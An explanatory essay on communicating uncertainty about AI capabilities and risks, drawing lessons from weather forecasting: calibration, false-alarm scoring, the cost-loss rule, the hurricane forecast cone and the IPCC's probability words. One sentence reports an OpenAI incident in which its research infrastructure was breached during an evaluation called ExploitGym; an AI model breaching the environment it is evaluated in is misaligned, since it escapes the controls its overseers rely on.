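# Communicating Uncertainty about AI Capabilities and Risks: What Weather Forecasting Teaches

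## Forecasts, warnings and claims about AI: the basic ideas

Uncertainty communication means telling people what may happen, how likely it is and how far they can rely on the judgement. Weather services do it every day. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), researchers who test their systems and officials who may regulate them now have to do it too, often about events with few or no precedents.

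Two examples show how much weather and AI forecasts can differ in scale. The US National Weather Service routinely publishes forecasts such as a 30 percent chance of showers on Tuesday. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that the number is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at one particular spot, in a period that typically lasts 12 hours. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

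Someone planning a picnic can act on the rain forecast almost without thinking. Everyone knows what counts as rain and will know by Tuesday evening whether it fell, and thousands of earlier forecasts can be compared with the weather that followed. Moving the picnic indoors is also easy. The AI forecast gives a number and a date too, but its reader needs to find out more. It concerns AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and people could still disagree about when that has happened. The reader also needs to know whether 35–65% is the spread among several forecasters or the uncertainty of each one, how accurate the same people's earlier forecasts were, and what a school-leaver or a senator should do differently at 65% than at 35%.

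### Forecasts, warnings and track records

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, preferably with a probability. A warning also calls on people to act, because whoever issues it has already judged the danger likely and serious enough to need a response. The US National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) describes tornado and severe-storm warnings as combining a clear message about the approaching hazard with a recommendation of what to do.

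The usual test of a forecaster who uses probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, about 30% occur. The test needs many forecasts because, as Fischhoff (2012) pointed out in *Communicating Uncertainty*, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. For example, the boldest of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts put the chance below 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Less than three months later, the group concluded in a November post that this had happened, relying mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one leading AI company by an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so the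 surprise alone does not prove the forecasters badly calibrated. But it is more likely with an overconfident model than with a good one, and the group looked for the fault in its model.

Forecasting skill requires both calibration and the ability to separate wet days from dry ones. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are no help because they are the same for wet and dry days.

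That constant 30% comes from a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to estimate how often an event happens. In weather, the reference class is the climate record. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) uses it as the zero point for a forecast's value, so a forecast that leads to worse decisions than the long-run frequency would has negative value. No such record exists for AI that automates all white-collar work. One could count earlier AI milestones, or earlier technologies that people expected to replace most office work, and each choice would give a different frequency. Some experts object to any probability that is not based on the frequency of repeated events. In Fischhoff's account, their opponents reply that even calculated frequencies require judgement, for instance that the climate is stable enough for old records to apply. Both sides can accept that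 a number without a reference class expresses somebody's degree of belief, so readers need to know whose belief it is and what it is based on.

### Likelihood, confidence and missing knowledge

Climate scientists distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the distinction for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Report authors express it in words, from very low to very high, and it is not a probability. For example, a fair coin has a 50% likelihood of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is very high. Someone who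 knows nothing about either team may also give one of them a 50% likelihood of winning tonight's match, but confidence in that figure is close to nil.

A single number hides this difference, and a phrase can too. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they meant that they did not know. US seasonal forecasters labelled areas on their maps "equal chances" where none of their tools had shown any skill. The National Research Council objected that the label could also mean the forecasters believed warm, normal and cool seasons were equally likely there.

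The two terms reflect two different sources of doubt. Some uncertainty comes from chance. Nobody can predict a coin toss, however much they study the coin. Some comes from missing knowledge, as when the coin has already landed but is hidden under someone's hand, or when it may be a trick coin. The uncertainty in a rain forecast is mostly like that of a coin toss. The European weather centre ECMWF produces a set of forecasts for the same day and takes the share in which an event occurs as its probability. Better instruments would remove some of the doubt, but the remaining errors behave much like chance and even out over hundreds of days.

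Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from incomplete knowledge rather than chance, like not knowing whether a coin is a trick coin. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast an earlier milestone, an AI system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Their main model, fitted to the 1.7-fold acceleration, gave a median of February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation gave July or September 2027, and another, based on staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work, gave mid-2028. The methods give different dates, and nobody knows which method is right. If they all share a mistaken assumption, the true uncertainty is wider than the gap between those dates. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of the system they are studying. The forecast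 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, which is a matter of human choice.

The distinction matters in practice because more evidence reduces missing knowledge, so waiting or paying for tests can be worthwhile. Errors from missing knowledge also tend to occur together. Bad luck with Tuesday's rain forecast does not affect Wednesday's, but a forecaster who has misunderstood how AI progress works will repeat the error in every forecast based on that understanding. Outsiders may also lack evidence that already exists. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company's managers had the right to redact non-public information, and they removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Readers of the published assessment can learn METR's estimate, but they have less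 reason to be confident in it than METR had.

### Scoring warnings

Because a warning is yes-or-no, forecasters need different tools to score it than to score a probability. They arrange the four possible outcomes in a two-by-two table, as in Newcastle University's *Contingency Table*, which covers flood alarms. Suppose a service issues 100 warnings in a year, the event follows 25 of them, and 10 more events occur without a warning.

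| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit: 25 | False alarm: 75 |
| No warning | Miss: 10 | All clear: number unknown |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed:

false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 75 ÷ 100 = 75%.

The probability of detection is the share of events that a warning preceded:

hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 25 ÷ 35 ≈ 71%.

So the same service is wrong three times out of four when it warns, and it catches about seven events in ten. Both descriptions are correct, and a newspaper could use the first for a hostile story and the second for a friendly one. Neither formula uses the bottom right-hand cell, which is convenient because it is hard to count the times a tornado did not happen. The false alarm rate, which is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, does use that cell. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for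 Binary Categorical Forecasts* defines the rate as the share of non-events for which a warning was out. If the year held 10,000 occasions on which the service might have warned, 9,890 of them were all clears, and the false alarm rate is 75 ÷ 9,965, or about 0.75%. The false alarm ratio is 75%, about a hundred times higher.

For a given level of skill, improving one of the two main scores worsens the other. A service that warns all the time will detect every event but have a very high false alarm ratio. It can reduce false alarms by warning only when it is nearly certain, but then it will miss events. The right balance depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, which is not a meteorological question.

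### When a false alarm is the right result

The cost-loss rule makes that dependence exact. Let C be the cost of protective action, L the loss that the action prevents, and p the probability of the event. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing pays L if the event comes, which on average is p × L. Protective action therefore pays when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ L.

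*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers run to the hillside, each loses an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The threshold is 60 ÷ 600, or 10%.

Suppose the boy is well calibrated and sees signs that a wolf is coming, which he gives a 20% chance. The villagers' expected loss if they stay at home is 0.2 × $600, or $120, while coming costs them $60. He should therefore cry wolf, even though there will probably be no wolf. Over 100 such evenings, the villagers will run out for nothing 80 times, but they will spend $6,000 on responding and save $12,000 worth of sheep. Their false alarm ratio is 80%, yet all 100 decisions were correct, and a village that punished the boy for his record would be $6,000 poorer. If every warning came at just above the 10%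 threshold, nearly 90% of them would be false and the policy would still break even.

A low threshold can lead to fewer false alarms than this, since some warnings go out when the danger is nearly certain. Roulston and Smith show that if all probabilities from 0 to 100% were equally common, a threshold of t would give a false alarm ratio of (1 − t) ÷ 2, which is 45% for a threshold of 10%.

Roulston and Smith were mainly concerned that the rule assumes the villagers will keep coming. Suppose instead that fewer people respond when the threshold is lower, so that only 10% of them respond at a threshold of 10%. If probabilities are spread evenly and the wasted hour matters very little compared with the loss, the best threshold then rises from near zero to about 58%. That figure depends on a response curve that they assumed for the sake of argument; they called the real relationship poorly understood.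 The harm a false alarm does beyond the wasted hour therefore depends on how people behave, which arithmetic cannot determine.

Under this rule, the forecaster supplies p, and the people at risk supply C and L, which vary from person to person. A forecaster who issues only a warning, without a probability, implicitly assumes a cost and a loss for everyone. These assumptions matter more with AI, because the costs of action are disputed and the losses may be enormous. When L is large enough, action is worthwhile even at a very small p. The argument then shifts to whether p is 1% or one in a million, a range in which no one has a record of calibration, and to whether the action would work. A measure that averts half the loss is worth its cost only if p is twice as high.

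### Four kinds of statement about AI, and two audiences

How much these tools help depends on the kind of statement. A measured capability reports what an existing system did on a test. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval reflects uncertainty about an existing model, not about the future. It is wide largely because the test had few very long tasks, so better tests could narrow it, though *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

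A forecast of future capability can look almost identical. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. These figures are also a range in hours, but they cover progress that had not yet happened, and they can be checked against METR's measurements at the end of the year. By March Cotra already considered them much too conservative.

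A risk estimate gives the probability of a harm. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave one that was reported around the world. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept Hubinger's lower bound in the headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" and reported a 10% chance within ten years, adding that Hubinger considered current risks low. There are no past extinctions by AI to serve as a reference class for such an estimate. Calibration cannot test it either, because it concerns a single event that no one would survive to record. The estimate can still matter for decisions. Fischhoff recalls that in 2005 most public health experts put the chance of bird flu spreading efficiently between people within three years at around 10%.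 With an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, that was plenty of reason for concern, though no pandemic of that flu followed.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. OpenAI, another leading AI company, published a brief report on a breach of its research infrastructure on July 19, 2026, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the web forum LessWrong, drew attention to it. With an incident report, the event is known to have happened, and the uncertainty is about its causes, its extent, and whether it was a freak event or the first of many. Incident reports could also provide the cases for a reference class of AI accidents. A warning may be based on any of the four kinds of statement, and people who hear it need to know which.

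Audiences also differ in what they can do when a statement leaves out information they need. Publics (plural because office workers, parents and investors have different things at stake) mostly see these statements as headlines. Policymakers can order an analysis or demand to see the assumptions, and other people bear most of the consequences of their decisions. Fischhoff observes that elite decision-makers may be able to insist on clarity from their experts, while members of the general public can do little about an ambiguous message or an accusation that they misunderstood it. The National Research Council concluded that a single forecast product is unlikely to serve such a mixed audience, and recommended several. Most people who saw the "more than 10%" figure in September had only the headline, whereas a legislator can call the researcher to a hearing and ask about the assumptions behind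 it.

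## The hurricane forecast cone

In the spring of 1997, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The city had weeks to prepare and raised its dikes a few feet above that level. The river reached a little over 54 feet and flooded most of the city, and most of its roughly 50,000 residents had to leave. The forecast was about 10% too low, but many people had read 49 feet as the highest the river would go. A forecast of "49 feet, give or take six" would have given the same best guess and shown anyone deciding how high to build the dikes that 54 feet was possible.

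Participants in a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) recommended that forecasters give decision makers a "measuring stick" for judging a forecast's uncertainty, and that they expect misinterpretation. The hurricane forecast cone is probably the most familiar measuring stick in weather forecasting, and people have misinterpreted it for more than twenty years.

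### How forecasters build the cone

The National Hurricane Center, the branch of the Weather Service that forecasts tropical storms, introduced the cone in 2002. The cone is a pale shape on the map that starts at the storm's current position and widens along the forecast path. It marks where the centre of the storm will probably go. It originally covered the next three days, and since 2003 it has covered five.

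To draw the cone, a forecaster first predicts where the storm's centre will be in 12 hours, 24 hours and so on up to 120 (National Hurricane Center, 2026). The Center draws a circle around each predicted position, and the cone is the outline of all the circles together. To size the circle for three days ahead, the Center takes its three-day forecasts from the past five years and measures how far each storm's centre ended up from the predicted position. The radius is the 67th percentile of those distances, which means that two-thirds of the errors were no larger. Until 2007 the Center used the average error over the previous ten years instead.

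In 2026 the Atlantic circles have a radius of 39 nautical miles (45 miles) at one day ahead, 95 (109) at three days and 200 (230) at five. Most of the circles are 4–8% smaller than in 2025 because forecasts have improved.

So the cone is calibrated by construction, provided that this year's errors resemble those of the past five. Its reference class is also better than most forecasters have. But the centre of the storm will still be outside its circle about one time in three. That one-third chance is spread over all the land and sea beyond the circle, so the chance for any one town there is much smaller. It declines gradually with distance, with no sudden drop at the cone's edge.

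Because the reference class contains every recent storm in the same ocean, storms that are easy to forecast get circles the same size as storms that are hard to forecast. The Center's computer models may predict similar paths for one storm and widely scattered paths for another, but the two cones will be equally wide. *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* (Witt and Clegg, 2021) gives the example of Hurricane Irma in 2017. A number of its predicted tracks ran up either the east or the west coast of Florida, but the cone didn't show this. Hurricane Jeanne, in 2004, was forecast to loop, so its circles overlapped in a round blob that showed no direction. The Weather Service later paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to interview 12 meteorologists from six foreign weather services that rely on the cone. *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty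 Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (Eastern Research Group, 2020) reports that all of them were enthusiastic about a cone whose width would vary from storm to storm.

A circle also treats errors in direction and timing alike. A storm that follows the predicted path exactly, but half a day early, can be outside its circle while still well inside the cone. The timing error hardly affects whether the storm will come, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs to know how long they have to get out.

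Finally, the cone doesn't depend on the storm's size or strength. Wind, rain and storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore) can reach far beyond the area where the centre might pass. A town outside the cone can therefore flood even if the track forecast is perfect.

### Hurricane Charley and the skinny black line

Early versions of the map had a thin black line down the middle of the cone, joining the predicted positions. The line became highly controversial in Florida in August 2004, and *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reconstructs what happened. For 30 hours, from early Thursday, August 12, to late Friday morning, the line on the Center's maps for Hurricane Charley ran to Tampa Bay. At 2 p.m. on Friday it moved to Charlotte County, about 100 miles south. Less than two hours later Charley came ashore there with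 winds of 145 miles an hour, and many residents had not left.

Max Mayfield, then the Center's director, said that nobody there should have been surprised. The area had been inside the cone for four days and under a hurricane warning for 24 hours. This was a fair statement about the forecast, because the shift was well within the error that the cone displayed, but people had looked at the forecast track line instead.

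After the storm, several federal agencies surveyed residents. In each area surveyed, 57% to 68% of respondents called the cone graphic "very important" to their decision whether to evacuate. Among people in zones that even a weak hurricane could flood, 53% around Tampa Bay had left, compared with 31% on the southwest coast, where Charley struck. Roughly half of the southwest-coast respondents who stayed said they would have left if Charley had seemed to be heading straight for them.

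These numbers are consistent with the line having misled people, but they do not prove that it did. People also decide whether to leave based on official orders, the kind of house they live in, whether they have a car and what to do with their pets. Respondents also knew where Charley had gone when they answered, which made it easy to say they would have left. Broad and colleagues did not claim that the graphic had caused anyone to stay.

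The obvious remedy was to delete the line. Yet of 101 articles about the cone that Broad and colleagues collected from Florida newspapers, only 13% argued for removing it, while 42% told readers not to focus on it. Mayfield joked about having "Don't focus on the skinny black line" engraved on his tombstone. The Weather Service then put three designs on the web and received 962 comments. Of these, 540 favoured keeping the map as it was, 201 wanted coloured circles with no line, and 121 wanted the dots without the line. The comments came from hurricane enthusiasts rather than a sample of Floridians, and they showed which design people preferred, not how well they understood it. One commenter reported mentally joining the dots into a new line. Others thought the alternative designs had a larger cone, although the cone was the same size in all three.

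In 2009 the Center hid the track line on the default version of its map. Eight years later, a Weather Service assessment after Hurricane Matthew found that partners and the public still focused on the "skinny black line", according to Eastern Research Group's review of 56 earlier works. But the review also describes an experiment that complicates the case for hiding the line. Participants sat in a simulated living room with television, radio and newspapers while a hurricane approached. Those whose maps included the track line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the line, possibly because the line made the storm look more real.

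### What Floridians think the cone means

Broad later joined a University of Miami team that directly tested how well people understood the cone. For *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2021), the team recruited 2,847 Florida residents in 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents saw a real cone graphic, without the storm's name or date, and marked statements about it true or false.

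| Mistaken belief | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to suffer damage | 48% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the centre | 48% |
| The graphic shows the forecast size of the storm | 44% |
| The graphic shows where damage will occur | 40% |

Only 18% got all four questions about the cone itself right. Guessing would produce about 6%, so some respondents clearly did know what the cone meant. The 48% error rate on whether people outside the cone are safe is very close to the 50% expected from guessing on a true-or-false question. It could mean that most people had no clear idea what the cone meant or that half were firmly mistaken, though news reports tend to present figures like these as proof that half of Floridians believe they are safe outside the cone.

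Other answers suggest that part of the sample was not paying much attention. When asked which letter on the map would worry them most, 29% chose D, for depression, the weakest kind of storm, and only 26% chose M, for major hurricane. The sample was also young, with 60% under 35, and more educated than the state as a whole. Older people did better on the questions, so a representative survey might have found fewer errors. The 58% for the dotted area, which only meant "days four and five", is the hardest figure to dismiss because it is worse than guessing.

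### Hurricane Ian and the edge of the cone

Psychologists call the mistake about damage outside the cone the containment effect. People treat the drawn edge of an uncertainty region as the border between danger and safety. Jessica Witt, a psychologist who co-wrote the 2021 study, says this happens because people like categories. She explains in *Psychology researchers offer better tool for visualizing hurricane danger* (Manning, 2021) that people see things within a boundary as different in kind from things outside it.

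The cone's edge became a political issue after Hurricane Ian devastated Lee County, in southwest Florida, in September 2022. More than 100 people died, many of them in the storm surge. Governor Ron DeSantis and Deanne Criswell, head of the federal disaster agency, said that Lee County had not been in the cone in the days before landfall. They were wrong, according to the Miami Herald's *Folks misunderstand hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty,’ study shows* (2022). The northern half of the county, where the eye came ashore, had been inside the cone throughout, though at its very southern edge.

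The argument over whether Lee County was inside the cone is strange given how the Center draws it. The Center sets the cone's width at the 67th percentile of its forecast errors over the previous five years. Had it chosen the 60th percentile, the governor might have been right that the county was outside, but the danger there would have been the same. The worst damage was well south of the eye. Both sides treated the cone's edge as a test of whether residents had been warned, which it was never meant to be. Jamie Rhome, the Center's acting director, replied that hazards usually extend well outside the cone and that the Center had been trying for years to shift attention to them.

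The line also did harm again. A full evacuation of Lee County takes about two days, and two days before landfall the predicted centre was still well north of Tampa. County officials ordered people to leave just over 24 hours before landfall. The Herald's reporters added that nobody can know how many of the dead had misunderstood the map, how many had heard the order too late and how many could not afford to go.

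### Experiments with lines and dots

Real storms cannot separate these causes. Experimenters can, by showing the same forecast in different ways to people with nothing else to go on.

Ian Ruginski and colleagues compared five displays in 2016. Three were cones: the standard one, one without the centre line, and one whose colour faded as the probability fell. The other two were a single track with no uncertainty and an ensemble, a bundle of lines that each show one possible track. Participants estimated the damage to an offshore platform on a scale from 1 (no damage) to 7 (severe damage). With any of the cones, they expected more damage at the centre of the path when the storm was due to arrive later, but with the ensemble they expected less. The cone is wider at later times, and people seemed to read its width as the size of the storm.

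Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, checked that explanation by asking about size directly. They told 179 University of Utah students, few of whom had ever been in a hurricane, to assume that the hurricane would hit an oil rig, and asked how large or how strong it would be when it got there. At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone expected the storm to grow 0.69 of a step more on a nine-step scale than students who saw lines did. For wind speed, the gap was 0.85 of a step. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group said that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, against 39% of the lines group. Neither display contained any information about size, so the lines reduced the mistake but did not eliminate it.

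Track lines can also mislead, because people tend to expect more damage where a line passes. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The right choice was always the rig nearer the centre of the bundle of lines. Students chose the farther rig in only 12 of 688 trials when the nearer rig lay on a line, but in 304 of 688 (44%) when the farther rig did. A third experiment also allowed the answer "equal damage". Excluding those answers, students chose the farther rig in 238 of 420 trials when it was on a line and in 1 of 481 when it was not. The exact position of a line means almost nothing, because each line is one sample from a great many possible tracks and the next run of the model would put it somewhere else.

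The University of Utah's announcement, *Interpreting hurricane forecast displays can be difficult for general public* (2017), extended the result from oil rigs to towns, suggesting that residents might leave if a line crosses their town and feel fairly safe if the lines pass on either side. This is a plausible guess.

Padilla and colleagues also cite studies in which even trained experts misread error bars, the kind of interval that METR prints around its time horizons. People can therefore misread the edges of an uncertainty range on charts as well as on maps.

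Witt and Clegg tried to keep the advantages of a bundle without the lines. Their display had 18 small square dots that moved quickly from the storm to the coast, each on its own path. Twelve stayed within the area a cone would have covered, and six travelled outside it. In the main experiment, students saw one town at a time, with either the dots or a cone, and decided whether to evacuate it. They evacuated towns well inside the cone's area about 95% of the time with either display. They evacuated towns beyond its edge 8% of the time with the cone and 39% of the time with the dots. With the cone, students became more likely to stay than to go once a town was just past the edge. With the dots, evacuations fell gradually, and students became more likely to stay only where the dots were sparse.

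The instructions in the cone condition told students that the region contained 67% of the predicted paths. Although this meant that a third of the paths lay outside, the students still took no action for the towns there. Printing the probability next to the cone would therefore probably not be enough, even if numbers are generally better than words.

Only eight students completed this experiment, though each made more than 200 decisions. Later work makes the result more credible. Manning reports that Witt and Clegg repeated the experiment with students in Florida, who knew much more about hurricanes, and got very similar results. If anything, the Floridians evacuated a narrower strip of coast with both displays. Witt, Labe and Clegg (2022) asked people which places needed to evacuate and which needed to prepare. They found the same sharp drop at the cone's edge and the same gradual decline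 with moving icons. Witt, Labe and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories*, again found that moving icons raised the risk people saw beyond the cone. People's readings of the display also varied with the density of the icons and with whether the icons formed one cluster or two. Varying the density is useful if it reflects the forecast, but a designer can also make a storm look more or less threatening by adding or removing icons.

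The dots' movement mattered little. When Witt and Clegg compared the moving dots with 18 static lines along the same paths, evacuation rates were about the same. The effect came from replacing a bounded area with separate examples.

Witt and Clegg's experiment can't show whether evacuating 39% of the towns outside the cone was a better decision, because they told students that both mistakes were costly but not how costly. By the cost-loss rule, a household with fixed costs should have a sharp cut-off at the distance where the chance of serious damage falls below C ÷ L. A family with a sick grandmother and a long drive should have a different cut-off from a young couple with a camper van. But people who see the cone put their cut-off at its edge, which depends on the Center's past errors, not on their own costs. People who see the dots rely less on the edge. As Witt and Clegg acknowledge,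 the dots would also lead more people to evacuate for storms that miss them, and nobody knows how those people would respond the next time.

Blurring the cone's edge may not bring the same benefit. *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation* (Millet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) tested two redesigns. One had a soft grey edge, and the other had three shades of grey for the 33rd, 50th and 67th percentiles, with watches and warnings on separate maps. Both came with instructions on how to read them. Forty-three students looked at nine past storms and divided 100 points among eight compass directions, according to where they thought the storm's centre would go. The researchers compared their answers with those of three experienced hurricane forecasters. Neither redesign brought the students' answers closer to the experts' or changed where the students looked on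 the screen. But the task tested judgements about the storm's direction, not about whether a particular town was safe, so a blurred edge might still weaken the containment effect.

### The 2026 redesign

In 2026 the Center made its largest changes to the cone in years. After two seasons of trials, the standard map now shows all hurricane and tropical storm watches and warnings on land. A watch means that such conditions are possible, and a warning means that forecasters expect them. Earlier maps marked watches and warnings only along the coast, but storms also do damage inland. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, cites Hurricane Michael, which did billions of dollars' worth of wind damage across Georgia in 2018, and Helene, whose floods killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina in 2024. The new map would have helped less with Helene's floods, since hurricane and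 tropical storm warnings are about wind.

The cone now has the same shading for all five days, without the dotted area that confused 58% of the Miami team's respondents.

The Center has been publishing an experimental cone alongside the standard map. In *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026), the National Weather Service invited comments on it until November 30. The experimental cone uses ellipses instead of circles. Forecasters separately measure how far past storms ran ahead of or behind the forecast, which sets each ellipse's length, and how far they strayed to the left or right, which sets its width. The ellipses are also larger than the circles, so that the storm's centre should fall within each one 90% of the time.

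Around Osceola's *NOAA, NHC show off AI advances in storm tracking*, a local news report from Florida, connects the new shape with Charley and Ian, which both moved almost parallel to the state's west coast before turning towards land. The landfall of such storms is hard to predict because they approach the coast at a shallow angle. If a storm meets a straight coast at a right angle, a sideways error of 20 miles in the forecast track moves the landfall by 20 miles. At an angle of 15 degrees, the same error moves it by 20 ÷ sin 15°, or about 77 miles.

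Going from 67% to 90% is a compromise that accepts the containment effect. If people treat the edge as the limit of danger, the Center can at least move it to where the storm's centre crosses it one time in ten instead of one time in three. If track errors followed a bell curve that was the same in every direction, a 90% circle would have a radius about 45% larger than a two-thirds circle, or roughly 138 nautical miles at three days instead of 95. The larger cone would include many more people, and the storm's centre would miss most of them. The experimental cone is also still sized from the track errors of the past five years, so it does not widen for a storm that is unusually hard to predict, and it contains no more information about the storm's size than the old one.

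An independent survey in Florida and Georgia has already tested the addition of inland warnings. In August 2026, Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* reported that Elizabeth Ray, Patrick Merle and Bradford Johnson showed respondents either the old coastal map or the new inland version. People who saw the new map were better at finding areas under a watch, but no better at finding areas under a warning, which is more urgent. They did not think they were at greater risk, and they were no more inclined to protect themselves.

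The university's summary omits the sample size, and a small survey can miss a modest effect. Perceived risk could also have stayed the same on average even if the map worked, because an accurate map should worry people in the coloured areas and reassure people outside them. The result on warnings is harder to excuse, because the new colours are meant to show where the warnings are. Ray also said that the old confusion between a wide cone and a big storm seemed hard to correct.

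### What a better drawing can fix

Some of the cone's faults clearly come from how it is drawn. The hard edge causes the sharp drop in evacuations, since the drop disappears when the same forecast is shown as lines or dots. The widening shape is largely why the storm seems to be growing. The dotted area was a bad choice of pattern, and the Center could remove it without losing anything. Using the same width for every storm is a statistical choice, which forecasters could also change.

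Through every redesign, people have kept looking for one mark on the map that settles what will happen at home. They used the black line, and when it was removed they joined the dots. With a cone they use the edge, and with a bundle of tracks they use the nearest line. Eastern Research Group describes a trial of moving hurricane icons in which people no longer confused uncertainty with storm size but thought the movement showed time passing. Designers have not found a display that people read without mistakes, but they can choose which mistake is least dangerous. For someone living just outside the cone, a gradual fade is surely safer than a sharp edge.

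Part of the reason is that the cone does not show what most residents want to know. Evans and colleagues held focus groups with 54 people in Miami, who wanted to know what to do and when. The cone shows where the storm's centre may go, so even people who read it correctly cannot learn this from it. The Center also publishes maps of wind, rain and surge, but most of the Floridians who were shown these by the Miami team did not understand them either, according to the Miami Herald.

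Understanding is also only one of the things that move people to act. Eastern Research Group concluded from its review that the cone may have little effect on decisions. It can raise people's concern, but their past experience, beliefs and practical circumstances also determine whether they leave. In the Charley survey, however, most people called the cone very important. People may consult the cone closely and still do what they would have done without it. The Florida State result is consistent with this, and Ray advised pairing the cone with local information about expected impacts and what to do.

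## Words and numbers for probability in weather and climate reports

Most forecasts reach people as sentences, without a map. The writer can give the probability as a number, as in "a 30% chance of rain", or as a verbal probability term, such as "likely" or "unlikely". Most people prefer to use words, because words feel natural and a number can look more exact than the speaker's knowledge. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, warns that using words can create an "illusion of communication", in which speaker and listener attach different probabilities to the same word without noticing.

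Most advisory organisations have tried to solve this problem by defining a standard list of words for probability. After the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, intelligence agencies made rules for how their analysts should express probability. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) notes that virtually all of them chose such a list. Psychologists have tested the list used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) more thoroughly than any other.

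### The IPCC's two scales

Mastrandrea and colleagues gave the panel's authors seven terms for likelihood.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also write "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

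The ranges overlap: "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so it includes "very likely" and "virtually certain". This is useful when the evidence supports anything from 70% to 95%, because that range would not fit into a single category if "likely" stopped at 90%. But people don't normally use the word this way. If a doctor says a patient will "likely" recover, the family will assume that recovery is not very likely, or the doctor would have said so. Readers who interpret a climate report the same way will take "likely" to mean 66% to 90%.

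Confidence has its own scale of five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. To choose a level, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, though no formula links them. Authors should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they don't need to state the confidence. A reader who knows this rule can infer from "likely" alone that the authors have high or very high confidence. Other readers may see "likely" in one line and "medium confidence" in the next and think they are two points on the same scale.

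Specialists also have trouble with this. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three of the panel's special reports, cites criticism that authors applied the rules inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report. Critics also said that the differences between evidence and agreement ratings, confidence levels and likelihood terms remained unclear.

### What readers think the words mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values that might have been intended. One group saw only the words. A second group could click a button to see the IPCC's table. Two more groups read the sentences in a dual format, with a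 numerical range printed next to each term.

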